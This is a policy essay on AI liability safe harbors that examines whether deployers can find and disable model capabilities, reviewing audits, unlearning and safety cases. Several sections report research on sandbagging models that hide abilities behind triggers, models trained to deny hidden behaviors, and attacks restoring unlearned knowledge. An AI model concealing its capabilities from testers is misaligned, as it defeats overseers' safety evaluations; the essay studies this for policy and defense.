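Suppose a clinic pays $300 a month for a hosted model to write letters to patients and other doctors. The model can also recommend drug doses. The clinic could turn this off on the settings page, but nobody there has changed the setting. A nurse asks how much of a blood thinner to give a patient with failing kidneys. The model recommends twice the safe dose, the nurse gives it, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient's losses come to $1 million, and the clinic loses $50,000 in income while it investigates.

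Suppose a company releases an open-weight model for free. The model's advanced knowledge of virology is in a separate module, and the company explains how to delete that module. A man who wants to start an epidemic downloads the model, keeps the module and uses its advice to infect people who have never heard of the company.

The clinic and the downloader both leave a dangerous capability on. The clinic has no reason to want bad dosing advice and might have turned that capability off if someone had thought about it, while the downloader chose the model for its virology. His crime does not automatically excuse the developer, because in Geer's USB example the operating system's maker is liable even though someone else supplied the malicious program.

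### The six premises

Nobody seems to have set out the full argument for an AI version of the rule. Reconstructed from the software proposal, it needs six premises:

1. The deployer can find out what the model can do.
2. The deployer can turn off a named capability.
3. The model is still useful without that capability.
4. The capability stays off until the deployer decides otherwise.
5. Deployers are able and motivated to choose well.
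6. The deployer's choice protects the people whom the model could harm.

If all six hold, a developer who provides the switch could owe very little without leaving anyone much worse protected than under ordinary liability.

The argument starts with knowledge because a deployer cannot make decisions about a capability it doesn't know exists. The clinic bought a tool to write letters and may not realise that it also answers questions about doses. Geer (2017) warned that algorithms become harder to question as they become more efficient, and demanded to be able to ask an algorithm "Why did you do that?" and get a meaningful answer. Gary McGraw, a specialist in machine-learning security, complained to Duo that companies making the big models don't explain how they manage the risks and "just say, 'Here's the box'".

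Tests could partly replace inspection. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball points out that a doctor worried about malpractice needs good evaluations of a model, and would learn little from a law against using AI irresponsibly. The premise would be false if models regularly turned out to have dangerous capabilities that competent testers had missed. Geer suspects that AI can be tested realistically only in live use, in which case the clinic's patient could be harmed before anyone found the problem.

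Disabling a capability has to do more than make the model refuse an obvious question. A strict test compares the model with one that was not trained on the subject. If the disabled model still does better, for example when someone rephrases the question or splits it into parts, it still has the capability. The clinic case may not require such a strict test, because a filter that blocks ordinary dosing questions would have stopped the nurse. The downloader will look for a way around any filter, so in that case the knowledge itself has to be removed from the model.

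Because a model's output is partly random, lawmakers may also have to define "off" as a rate. Suppose a model with dosing advice turned off still answers one dosing question in a thousand. If a clinic chain's staff ask 50 such questions each working day, they will get about a dozen answers a year. Lawmakers would have to specify in the statute whether that is good enough.

Usefulness matters because a switch that ruins the product gives the deployer no real choice. The clinic's letters must mention medicines and doses, so removing everything the model knows about drugs would spoil the letters. The clinic needs a model that can copy a dose from the doctor's notes but won't recommend one. The premise fails wherever the wanted and unwanted capabilities depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method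 can separate them cleanly.

A deployer also needs a disabled capability to stay off, or it will bear a risk that it believed it had removed. The premise would be false if a routine update, an employee without authority or unrelated further training could bring the capability back. In the interview with The Cipher Brief, Geer worried that generative AI might in effect update itself constantly and invisibly to the user. He wanted any system that updates automatically to at least be able to roll back automatically. With an open-weight model, the deployer controls the updates, but anyone who obtains a copy can try to restore what the developer removed.

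The fifth premise is that the deployer has both the skill and the motive to take precautions in the developer's place, which matters because immunity weakens the developer's own reason to be careful. Kamp's complaint about unlicensed computer staff also applies to whoever sets up the clinic's model, and he adds in ACM Queue that nobody asks such people about liability insurance. The clinic has a motive if it must compensate the patient, but a weaker one if the claim far exceeds what it and its insurer could pay. Evidence that most deployers never change the original settings would count heavily against this premise, as would evidence that they profit from risky capabilities while others bear the harm.

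Protection for outsiders is the hardest part of the argument to defend. The patient did not choose the model or its settings. If the developer is immune, the patient has to rely on the clinic to use good judgement and to have enough money to pay compensation if there is an accident. The downloader's victims are worse off, because the person who controls the model's settings wants to hurt them.

A defender of the rule could reply that the company should delete the virology module before releasing the weights and give the full model only to vetted laboratories. This might work if nobody could restore the missing knowledge. But the protection would then come from the developer's decision, so it would be no reason to excuse developers who leave that decision to downloaders. Credential checks like Wybitul's wouldn't solve the problem either, since someone who controls the weights and the computer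 could remove them. A developer could also argue that the downloader would have found the same information elsewhere. That may be a good defence on causation, but it would apply equally to a model with no switch.

### Four versions of the safe harbor

A legislature could make the bargain much narrower than Kamp and Geer did. The following versions are hypothetical, and no bill appears to contain them:

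- Full immunity: a developer that provides suitable switches owes only a refund, whatever the model does.
- Capability immunity: the developer owes only a refund for harm done through a capability that the deployer could have disabled. It remains liable for everything else.
- Deployer-loss immunity: the developer owes the deployer only a refund, but outsiders keep all their claims.
- Presumption of care: courts assume that the developer took reasonable care, and the claimant can overturn the assumption with evidence.

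Suppose that, without a safe harbor, a court would order the developer to pay $400,000 of the patient's losses and all $50,000 of the clinic's. Suppose also that a refund covers one year's fees, which are $3,600.

| Version | What the developer owes in the clinic case | What the developer owes the downloader's victims |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $450,000 | Its baseline liability |
| Full immunity | $3,600 | Nothing |
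| Capability immunity | $3,600 | Nothing |
| Deployer-loss immunity | $403,600 | Its baseline liability |
| Presumption of care | $450,000 if the claimants overturn the presumption, otherwise nothing | Its baseline liability if they overturn it, otherwise nothing |

Full immunity requires all six premises to hold for every capability that could seriously hurt someone, including those the deployer cannot do without. Capability immunity requires them only for capabilities the deployer can turn off. If the model garbled a diagnosis in a letter, the developer would be liable under capability immunity but not under full immunity, because the clinic could not turn off letter writing and still use the product.

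Capability immunity would encourage developers to build more switches, since each one would reduce their liability. But a developer could add a switch for its model's riskiest capability, leave that capability on by default, and gain protection without making anyone safer. Courts would also have to decide which capability caused the harm. If the model puts the wrong dose in a letter, the clinic will blame the letter writing and the developer the dosing advice. The statute would have to exclude a single switch for the whole model, because that switch would otherwise give the developer full immunity.

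The case for deployer-loss immunity does not depend on the sixth premise, because the patient and the downloader's victims can still sue. But the immunity may be of little benefit to American developers unless the law first overrides the liability caps in their licences.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests a more ambitious agreement between developer and deployer, in which AI systems acting for each side would negotiate a contract dividing the risk. The developer would probably accept less risk from a hospital than from a florist. Participating developers would gain a shield against tort claims, and the contracts could include compensation for outsiders. A reader objected that the main dispute is about what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. The objection is strong because the patient would rely on terms that other people had negotiated. Ball does not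 expect such contracts to handle catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company's AI research causes by accident, so they would be little help with the downloader.

In Europe, the Product Liability Directive rules out full immunity and capability immunity for injuries to individuals. A presumption of care would make no difference in these cases because the directive imposes liability without fault. Deployer-loss immunity would be compatible with the directive where the deployer is a business.

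The claimant in an American negligence case already bears the burden of proof, so a presumption of care would change little unless it required stronger evidence than usual or made it harder to reach a jury. It could partly offset Ramakrishnan's proposal to make reaching a jury easier. It would also let a court consider whether the premises held in the particular case. The patient might rebut the presumption by showing that the developer's own tests had found dosing errors, or that the switch was too well hidden for any clinic to reasonably find.

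## Whether a deployer can find out what a model is able to do

The argument for an AI safe harbor starts from the premise that a deployer can find out what a model can do. This is easy for an ordinary capability that the deployer thinks to test. A clinic that bought a model to write letters could ask it twenty questions about doses, and if the model answered them, the clinic would know that it gives dosing advice. But the clinic might never think to ask, and if the model failed to answer, the clinic could not be sure that the ability was missing.

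### Why weights are unlike source code

A customer who wants to know whether a payroll program sends data over the internet can search its source code for the commands that open a connection. A deployer cannot search a model's weights for an ability this way, because no line in the file describes one and the same numbers help to produce answers on many different subjects.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the computer game Breakout. Astra worked out a strategy and encoded it in about 4% of the network's weights, leaving the rest at zero. Two AI models then translated the weights back into ordinary program code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The translation worked because the network was a program written in an unusual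 format. When a network is trained to play the game instead, nearly all of its weights end up with small non-zero values, and nobody has planned what each one does.

AI models can extract some information from a trained network's weights. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four small game-playing networks, and both models named the right game every time. On three new games the team had designed, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights in each of several image classifiers. It correctly inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. But it mistook a satellite photo classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, apparently because it was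 relying on its memory of a well-known dataset.

Larger networks are harder to read, and a large language model has billions of weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

The test closest to a deployer's problem used small language models with hidden malicious behavior. Astra, using only the weights, picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It never identified the malicious behavior or its trigger. A deployer with such a tool might learn that something was wrong with a model but would not know what to disable.

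### What a deployer can inspect

Most deployers will start with the developer's documents. A model card is a short description of a model, its intended uses and its test results, and a system card is usually a longer report that also covers safety testing. The RISE Act, a US bill from 2025, would make such disclosure a condition of protection from lawsuits, so it matters how much a card can prove.

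*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system card no longer shows that anyone understands the system well enough, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now write coherent-looking documents without any human understanding behind them. The paper describes a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could use to build its own safety argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Leading developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models.

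Benchmark scores are easier to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores show that the model is very capable in both fields. But the clinic can't use them to judge how well the model handles doses for patients with failing kidneys, and a score of 100% doesn't show how much harder a task the model could have done.

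A deployer could search published training data for subjects that worry it, but the search would have to be thorough. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model on 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text and only about 40 million tokens of virology. The virology text was about a quarter of one percent of the total, yet it measurably affected how well the model handled the subject.

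A model can also partly learn a subject that is missing from its training data. The same researchers trained a small model on children's stories but left out the category of stories about deadlines. The model still predicted the text of deadline stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training (a "compute ratio" of 0.65). A list of training data is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of what a model can do.

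A deployer can also run its own tests, within the limits the provider sets. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. An ordinary customer can test only the restricted service. Those tests may be enough to predict what the customer's own staff will get from it, but they don't show what the model could do if the restrictions failed.

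Interpretability tools examine what happens inside a model while it runs. To measure their value, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many varied passages to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Interpretability tools did less well, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

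The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger one might do better. The experiment also concerned what models tend to do, while a deployer deciding which capabilities to disable needs to know what a model can do. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that access to a model's internals would be enough for a deployer to list its capabilities.

### Why a failed test proves little

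Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Passing a test shows that a model can pass it, but a model that is able to pass may still fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or the wrong settings.

A deployer who relies on a single test score can badly underestimate a model. The small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on a set of mathematics problems. Ahmed recounts that researchers at MIT then had Astra edit 0.016% of the model's weights, and its score rose to 48.1%. The edit had not taught it mathematics. Goworek and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that the original model kept getting stuck in loops, and that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings for generating text.

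Good testers try hard to make a model succeed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends rewriting the prompts, supplying tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning the model until further effort brings little improvement. How much effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model. A clinic worried about misuse by hurried nurses needs much less testing than a laboratory worried about government hackers.

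Fine-tuning is especially informative because a little training can bring out an ability that prompts miss. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models that hid certain abilities by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of a task was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and sometimes restored other locked abilities too. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could be a problem once models can do things that no human can demonstrate.

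Testers also have to distinguish revealing an ability from teaching it. With enough training material, even a model that knew nothing about virology would learn some. Roland and colleagues therefore train every model on the same small sample, about half a million tokens, and include for comparison a model that had not been trained on the subject before. If the supposedly disabled model improves much more than that one, it had probably kept some of the knowledge. An attacker can use the same kind of training to restore a disabled capability, so the test also gives a rough idea of how hard that would be.

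Fine-tuning can show whether a model has a specific capability, but not what else the model can do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose hidden behavior with fine-tuning, but the auditor must already have examples of the suspected behavior. The researchers had not established how often the method misses hidden behavior or raises a false alarm.

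### Models that underperform on purpose

A developer could train a model to sandbag, which means to conceal its true capabilities during a test. Tests could also understate a model's capabilities by accident, if an attempt to remove a capability fails but still makes the model perform badly in tests. A safe harbor would make both possibilities more serious, because a developer could gain immunity by making a capability look disabled.

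In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to see whether experts could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless they received a hidden signal. One of these, Oak, showed its full ability at hacking exercises when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces, but not when it was indented by the usual four. The other three models were benign, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

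A blue team of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging. They received the weights and spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
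|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a weak model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They suspected Yew because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size, but it was as weak as it seemed.

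Fine-tuning on one correct answer exposed Cedar's hidden ability, and later analysis found that it would have exposed Oak's if the team had had time to try it on the hacking exercises. But it also raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points, so a developer that had honestly removed a capability could fail a fine-tuning test because its model learned quickly. The size of an improvement is also a poor measure of how much ability was hidden, since fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with 13 when Oak received its secret signal.

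These results come from two sandbaggers built on the same base model, so they don't provide a general detection rate. Models that sandbag for their own reasons might be harder to expose. The contest rules also barred the red team from letting a benign model's scores fall by more than five points, because the researchers knew of no reliable way to confirm that a model had genuinely lost an ability. The lack of such a test matters for any safe harbor that depends on a capability being disabled.

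### The inability safety case

In an inability safety case, a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do a certain dangerous thing, even with every safeguard removed. A safe harbor for disabled capabilities would require much the same argument about the model with the capability disabled, at least where the developer claims that the capability has been removed rather than blocked by a filter.

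Goemans and colleagues set out the steps for cyberattacks:

1. Describe how the harm could happen. For example, someone with technical knowledge but no expertise in cybersecurity uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.
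3. Set a pass mark by finding out how well people at each skill level do on those tasks without the model.
4. Test the model, both alone and assisting a person, and show that it stays below the pass mark.
5. Show that the testers tried hard enough and that the model was not sandbagging.

The argument fails if any of its steps is wrong. A developer in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to test it on tasks that the model performs badly. Attackers may also have better fine-tuning data than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws. The researchers suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for such surprises.

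Google DeepMind's safety policy relies on arguments of this kind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that if a model does badly enough on tests of dangerous capabilities, the company would typically argue that the model needs no further protection against misuse. The company also published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

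In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised the clarity of that case but judged that the tests gave only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and it was unclear whether the claim covered the language model alone or included its tools, memory and filters. The reviewers added that, in their experience of safety-critical industries, tests of a system's outward behavior are never enough on their own when a failure could be very serious.

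They also disputed the theory behind the tests. DeepMind had assumed that causing severe harm under normal supervision would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. But a faulty update with privileged access to millions of computers caused the CrowdStrike outage without any stealth. A developer could make the same mistake with a disabled capability by proving that a model lacks one ability when the harm comes about through another.

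It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release. The reviewers attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company. The review took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing all 16 configurations of Anthropic's model with four removable modules would take one person more than five years.

### What a duty to make models inspectable would require

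Kamp and Geer could make software open to inspection by requiring its source code, but for AI a legislature would have to specify what evidence of a model's capabilities developers must provide. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing makes it hard to check safety claims and to establish who is liable after an accident. It proposes capping liability for developers whose risk management a federal body has certified, and cites the 1957 law that limits what US nuclear operators owe after an accident. The cap would reward developers for documenting their risk management, not for letting users disable capabilities, but a safe harbor could require both.

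For an open-weight model, releasing the weights would be only the beginning. A useful duty would also require the developer to:

- publish its test tasks, prompts, tools and settings, so that others can repeat the tests;
- describe the training data by subject, including small specialised collections;
- report how far each disabled capability returns after a standard amount of fine-tuning, compared with a model that never learned the subject;
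- permit fine-tuning for testing in the licence.

The comparison model could be small to keep costs down. Deployers could share the work, because one competent laboratory's findings apply to every identical copy of the weights. But the developer cannot withdraw those copies if someone later finds a better way to elicit a capability. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a safety case for an open model to account for developments further in the future than one for a hosted model.

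A hosted provider could keep its weights secret if it let independent testers fine-tune the model and switch off its filters under a confidentiality agreement. It would have to state exactly which combination of model, tools, memory and filters they had tested, and give the results an expiry date. According to the review of DeepMind's case, under Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a result below the company's alert threshold covers models developed before the next round of tests. A deployer relying on a capability being disabled would need more, including notice of each change to the model and a new test when the change could affect that capability.

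Few clinics could interpret a fine-tuning experiment, so the provider would have to state the findings plainly next to the relevant setting, such as "This model can recommend drug doses, and this function is on."

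## Turning a capability off after training: permissions, filters and unlearning

Once a clinic knows that its model can recommend drug doses, it can decide whether to turn that capability off. There are four ways to do this after training. The table lists them in order, from controls in the software around the model to changes in the model's weights.

| Switch | Who can operate it | What stays in the weights | Does it count as disabling under the Kamp-Geer rule? |
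|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or permission | The deployer, or the provider of a hosted model | Everything | Yes for the tool, if the deployer holds the code that connects it |
| Filtering requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Everything | No, though a looser rule for hosted models might accept it |
| Training the model to refuse | The developer, or anyone who can fine-tune the weights | Nearly everything | No |
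| Unlearning | The developer, or anyone who can fine-tune the weights | Often much of the knowledge | Only if the capability is really gone |

### Tools and provider controls

Removing a tool is the most dependable way to turn off a capability because it works regardless of what the model knows. But it doesn't limit what the model can advise. A model that a clinic has disconnected from a pharmacy's ordering system could still write out a prescription for a nurse to copy.

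*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists other ways the provider of a hosted model can restrict it if it turns out to be dangerous after release. The provider can block particular users, cap requests, filter answers, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. OpenAI restricted access by user when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers.

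O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a provider cuts the number of requests allowed per hour after people use its model to destabilise a small country. The provider exempts customers such as emergency services, for whom a sudden restriction could be dangerous. Such controls leave the decision with the provider, whereas the Kamp-Geer rule gives it to the customer. These controls are also largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

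### Filters and refusals

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. The clinic could use one to block questions about doses. The filter would sometimes make mistakes, because a letter that properly mentions a patient's dose can look much like dosing advice.

A filter has to recognise the material it blocks. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter against pictures of Spider-Man, which can only work if it has learned what Spider-Man looks like. The product therefore still contains the unwanted information, even if the main model does not. A filter also does not meet the strict wording of clause 1, because it adds a second program without removing anything from the main model.

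Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests, usually by showing it pairs of answers and making the preferred one more likely. This changes the weights but leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on toxic language in which, after such training, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity could still detect the harmful content, and specially constructed prompts could bring the behavior back. Dosing advice is different, but there is little reason to expect refusal training to erase pharmacology more thoroughly.

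A deployer that cannot retrain the model can add an instruction such as "Do not recommend doses" to every prompt. Bogen and colleagues say such instructions are imprecise and may not work. Because they are best understood as requests to the model, a safe harbor that accepted them would protect developers for doing very little.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. It normally uses two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more contagious. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as encyclopedia articles.

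Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from the desired behavior. In unlearning the loss has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still performs well on the forget set. The retain loss rises when the model's behavior on the retain set changes. The developer chooses the number α. Increasing it better protects the model's other abilities but makes the forgetting less thorough.

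Unlearning suits clause 1 in one respect, because someone who holds the weights can choose a new subject after the model is finished. But they would have to assemble a forget set for it, which is a serious research task. For cybersecurity, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*) searched the code-sharing site GitHub extensively and filtered the results for the most relevant passages. A clinic could not do this for pharmacology without help, and with a hosted model it would need the provider to run the training.

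The simplest forget loss is the model's ordinary prediction error with the sign reversed, so that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. This method, called gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point and rewards nonsense. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about an invented author's books. A model retrained without the author's biography made up a plausible title, while a model that had collapsed answered "keen keen keen keen". Gradient ascent scores the second answer as better because it is even less like the original text.

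Gradient ascent may also leave the knowledge in the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns that gradient ascent can raise the error on the forget set without removing the internal patterns that encode the information, and that apparent success may come from moving the knowledge within the model.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed, works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, for the next layer to use. RMU disrupts those numbers when the text concerns the forbidden subject:

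1. Choose a layer and a random direction, and keep both fixed.
2. For text in the forget set, train the model so that the layer's activations move toward that random direction.
3. For text in the retain set, train the model to keep the activations it had before.

In symbols, with h for the activations at the chosen layer, the loss is:

total loss = ‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖²

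Here u is the random direction, c sets how far the activations should move along it, and the double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. If the training succeeds, a question about enhancing a virus produces noise at the chosen layer, so later layers receive no useful information. The activations for a question about the French Revolution stay almost unchanged.

A closely related version, CUT, replaces the random direction with one calculated from prompts. The researchers compare the model's activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" and "You are a novice at bioterrorism", then push its activations on the forget set toward those for the novice prompt. They found that they needed to train only three neighbouring layers, so the method takes little enough compute to use on fairly large models.

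*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains the random version as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge, which fits suppression better than removal. The paper also shows that the choice of direction can change the model in ways unrelated to the forbidden subject. Using a direction associated with truthfulness raised the language model Zephyr-7B's score on one test of truthful answers from 39.0% to 44.9%. The same technique could make a model more biased or more compliant while its developer claimed only to be disabling virology, so anyone testing the switch should also check for changes in the model's general behavior.

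### Making the model uncertain

Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) aims to make the model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose only the tokens 5, 10, 20 and 50 could follow "The daily dose is". If the model gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it gives each of them 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four tokens. MaxEnt trains the model toward this even distribution on the forget set, while the retain loss maintains its performance on other data.

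This avoids a serious weakness of gradient ascent. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that lowering the probability of the right token does not guarantee that the model becomes less certain. In the example, the model could shift the 97% probability from the correct dose to a wrong one. For a clinic, a model that confidently recommends the wrong dose is worse than the original model.

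*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which proposed the method, gives a similar reason. Earlier methods were meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget set, but nobody can predict how such a model would answer, and it might invent things. The paper recommends that unlearned models avoid the subject or plainly show ignorance of it. A clinic would therefore want a refusal or a filter as well, even if the unlearning worked perfectly.

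In experiments by Roland and colleagues, MaxEnt reduced the unwanted knowledge only modestly. After 2,000 training steps, a model's performance on the subjects it should have forgotten matched that of an ordinary model 84% of the way through training. The corresponding figures were 93% for specialist subjects it should have kept and 96% for general text. The developer would have to repeat this training for every combination of subjects it wanted to offer, though each run would cost far less than training a new model.

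### What a low WMDP score shows

Most claims that unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge rely on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, lists 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

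The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms a component of it. For example, a question might concern laboratory methods for reconstructing a virus. None covers how to build a weapon, because publishing such a question would help attackers. At least two experts checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed too sensitive.

Each question has four answers to choose from, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. With more than a thousand questions, luck alone would rarely move that score by more than 2.5 points. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, which is slightly better than guessing, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is no better than guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

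A model whose WMDP score falls to chance no longer picks the right answers to these questions when asked in the usual way. Li and colleagues give two reasons to think the loss goes further. They withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and the models' scores on these were similar to their WMDP scores both before and after unlearning. They also trained simple statistical tools to read the answers from the models' internal activity, and these did only slightly better than guessing.

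The score still leaves several possibilities open:

- The knowledge may remain. An automated attack that searches for a prompt to unlock the answer failed against CUT in two informal trials, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite later versions of the attack that worked much better against RMU.
- The user may supply what is missing. Someone can paste a scientific paper into the request and ask the model to explain it, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.
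- The model may be broken. A model that answers every question with gibberish, or always chooses A, will also score about 25%.
- The test may miss the relevant skill. Breaking into a network takes planning and repeated attempts as well as knowledge of facts.

A high score is also limited evidence, because a model may know many individual facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. WMDP is therefore a useful warning sign, but a poor basis for immunity if a developer can choose its own unlearning method and stop as soon as the score falls to 25%.

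### Side effects on other abilities

Unlearning usually damages knowledge that a legitimate user would want, especially knowledge close to the forbidden subject. After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of general biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. This happened partly because Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so the training had no examples of harmless virology to protect. They had also collected a specialist retain set, but found that training on text close to the forbidden subject taught the model some of what they were trying to remove. They did not try to unlearn the knowledge tested by the chemistry questions, because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general abilities.

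More recent measurements show the same pattern. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, pushing activations toward a random direction lowered Mistral-7B's WMDP score from 55.7% to 25.5% and its MMLU score from 59.6% to 53.6%. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.9%.

An average over 57 subjects can hide larger losses in a few of them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) therefore tested neighbouring subjects separately, using the MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows four of the 12 unlearning methods they applied to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are relative changes, so a 50% fall would take a score from 60% to 30%.

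| Method | Fall in WMDP score | Fall in neighbouring subjects | Prediction of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | Unchanged |
| Adaptive RMU, a variant | 53.9% | 49.2% | Unchanged |
| Negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent | 29.4% | 16.4% | Slightly worse |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | Severely damaged |

Gradient ascent reduced WMDP scores to chance, but only by severely damaging the model. RMU was the most selective of the four, though a virology laboratory would still notice the difference. Three of the 12 methods had almost no effect on the model. Results also depended on the model, and RMU barely changed the larger Qwen3-32B. A safe harbor would therefore have to require tests of each model a developer had treated, rather than simply approve RMU as a method.

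Unlearning can also make a model worse at unrelated subjects. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made models forget small sets of Wikipedia passages and then tested them on other topics. With gradient ascent and no retain set, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the passages it should have forgotten, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic and 2.9 points on distant topics. Su and colleagues could partly predict this damage by comparing the texts, without running the unlearning. A developer could use this prediction to warn a clinic that switching off one subject would probably make the model worse at another.

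Some newer methods do better. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) starts from pairs of similar questions, one harmless and one dangerous, such as how to check a security patch and how to write an attack. The method records which directions in the model's activations the harmless questions use and allows changes only in the remaining directions. In the layers Ronchetti altered, the harmless questions needed on average only 8% of the available dimensions.

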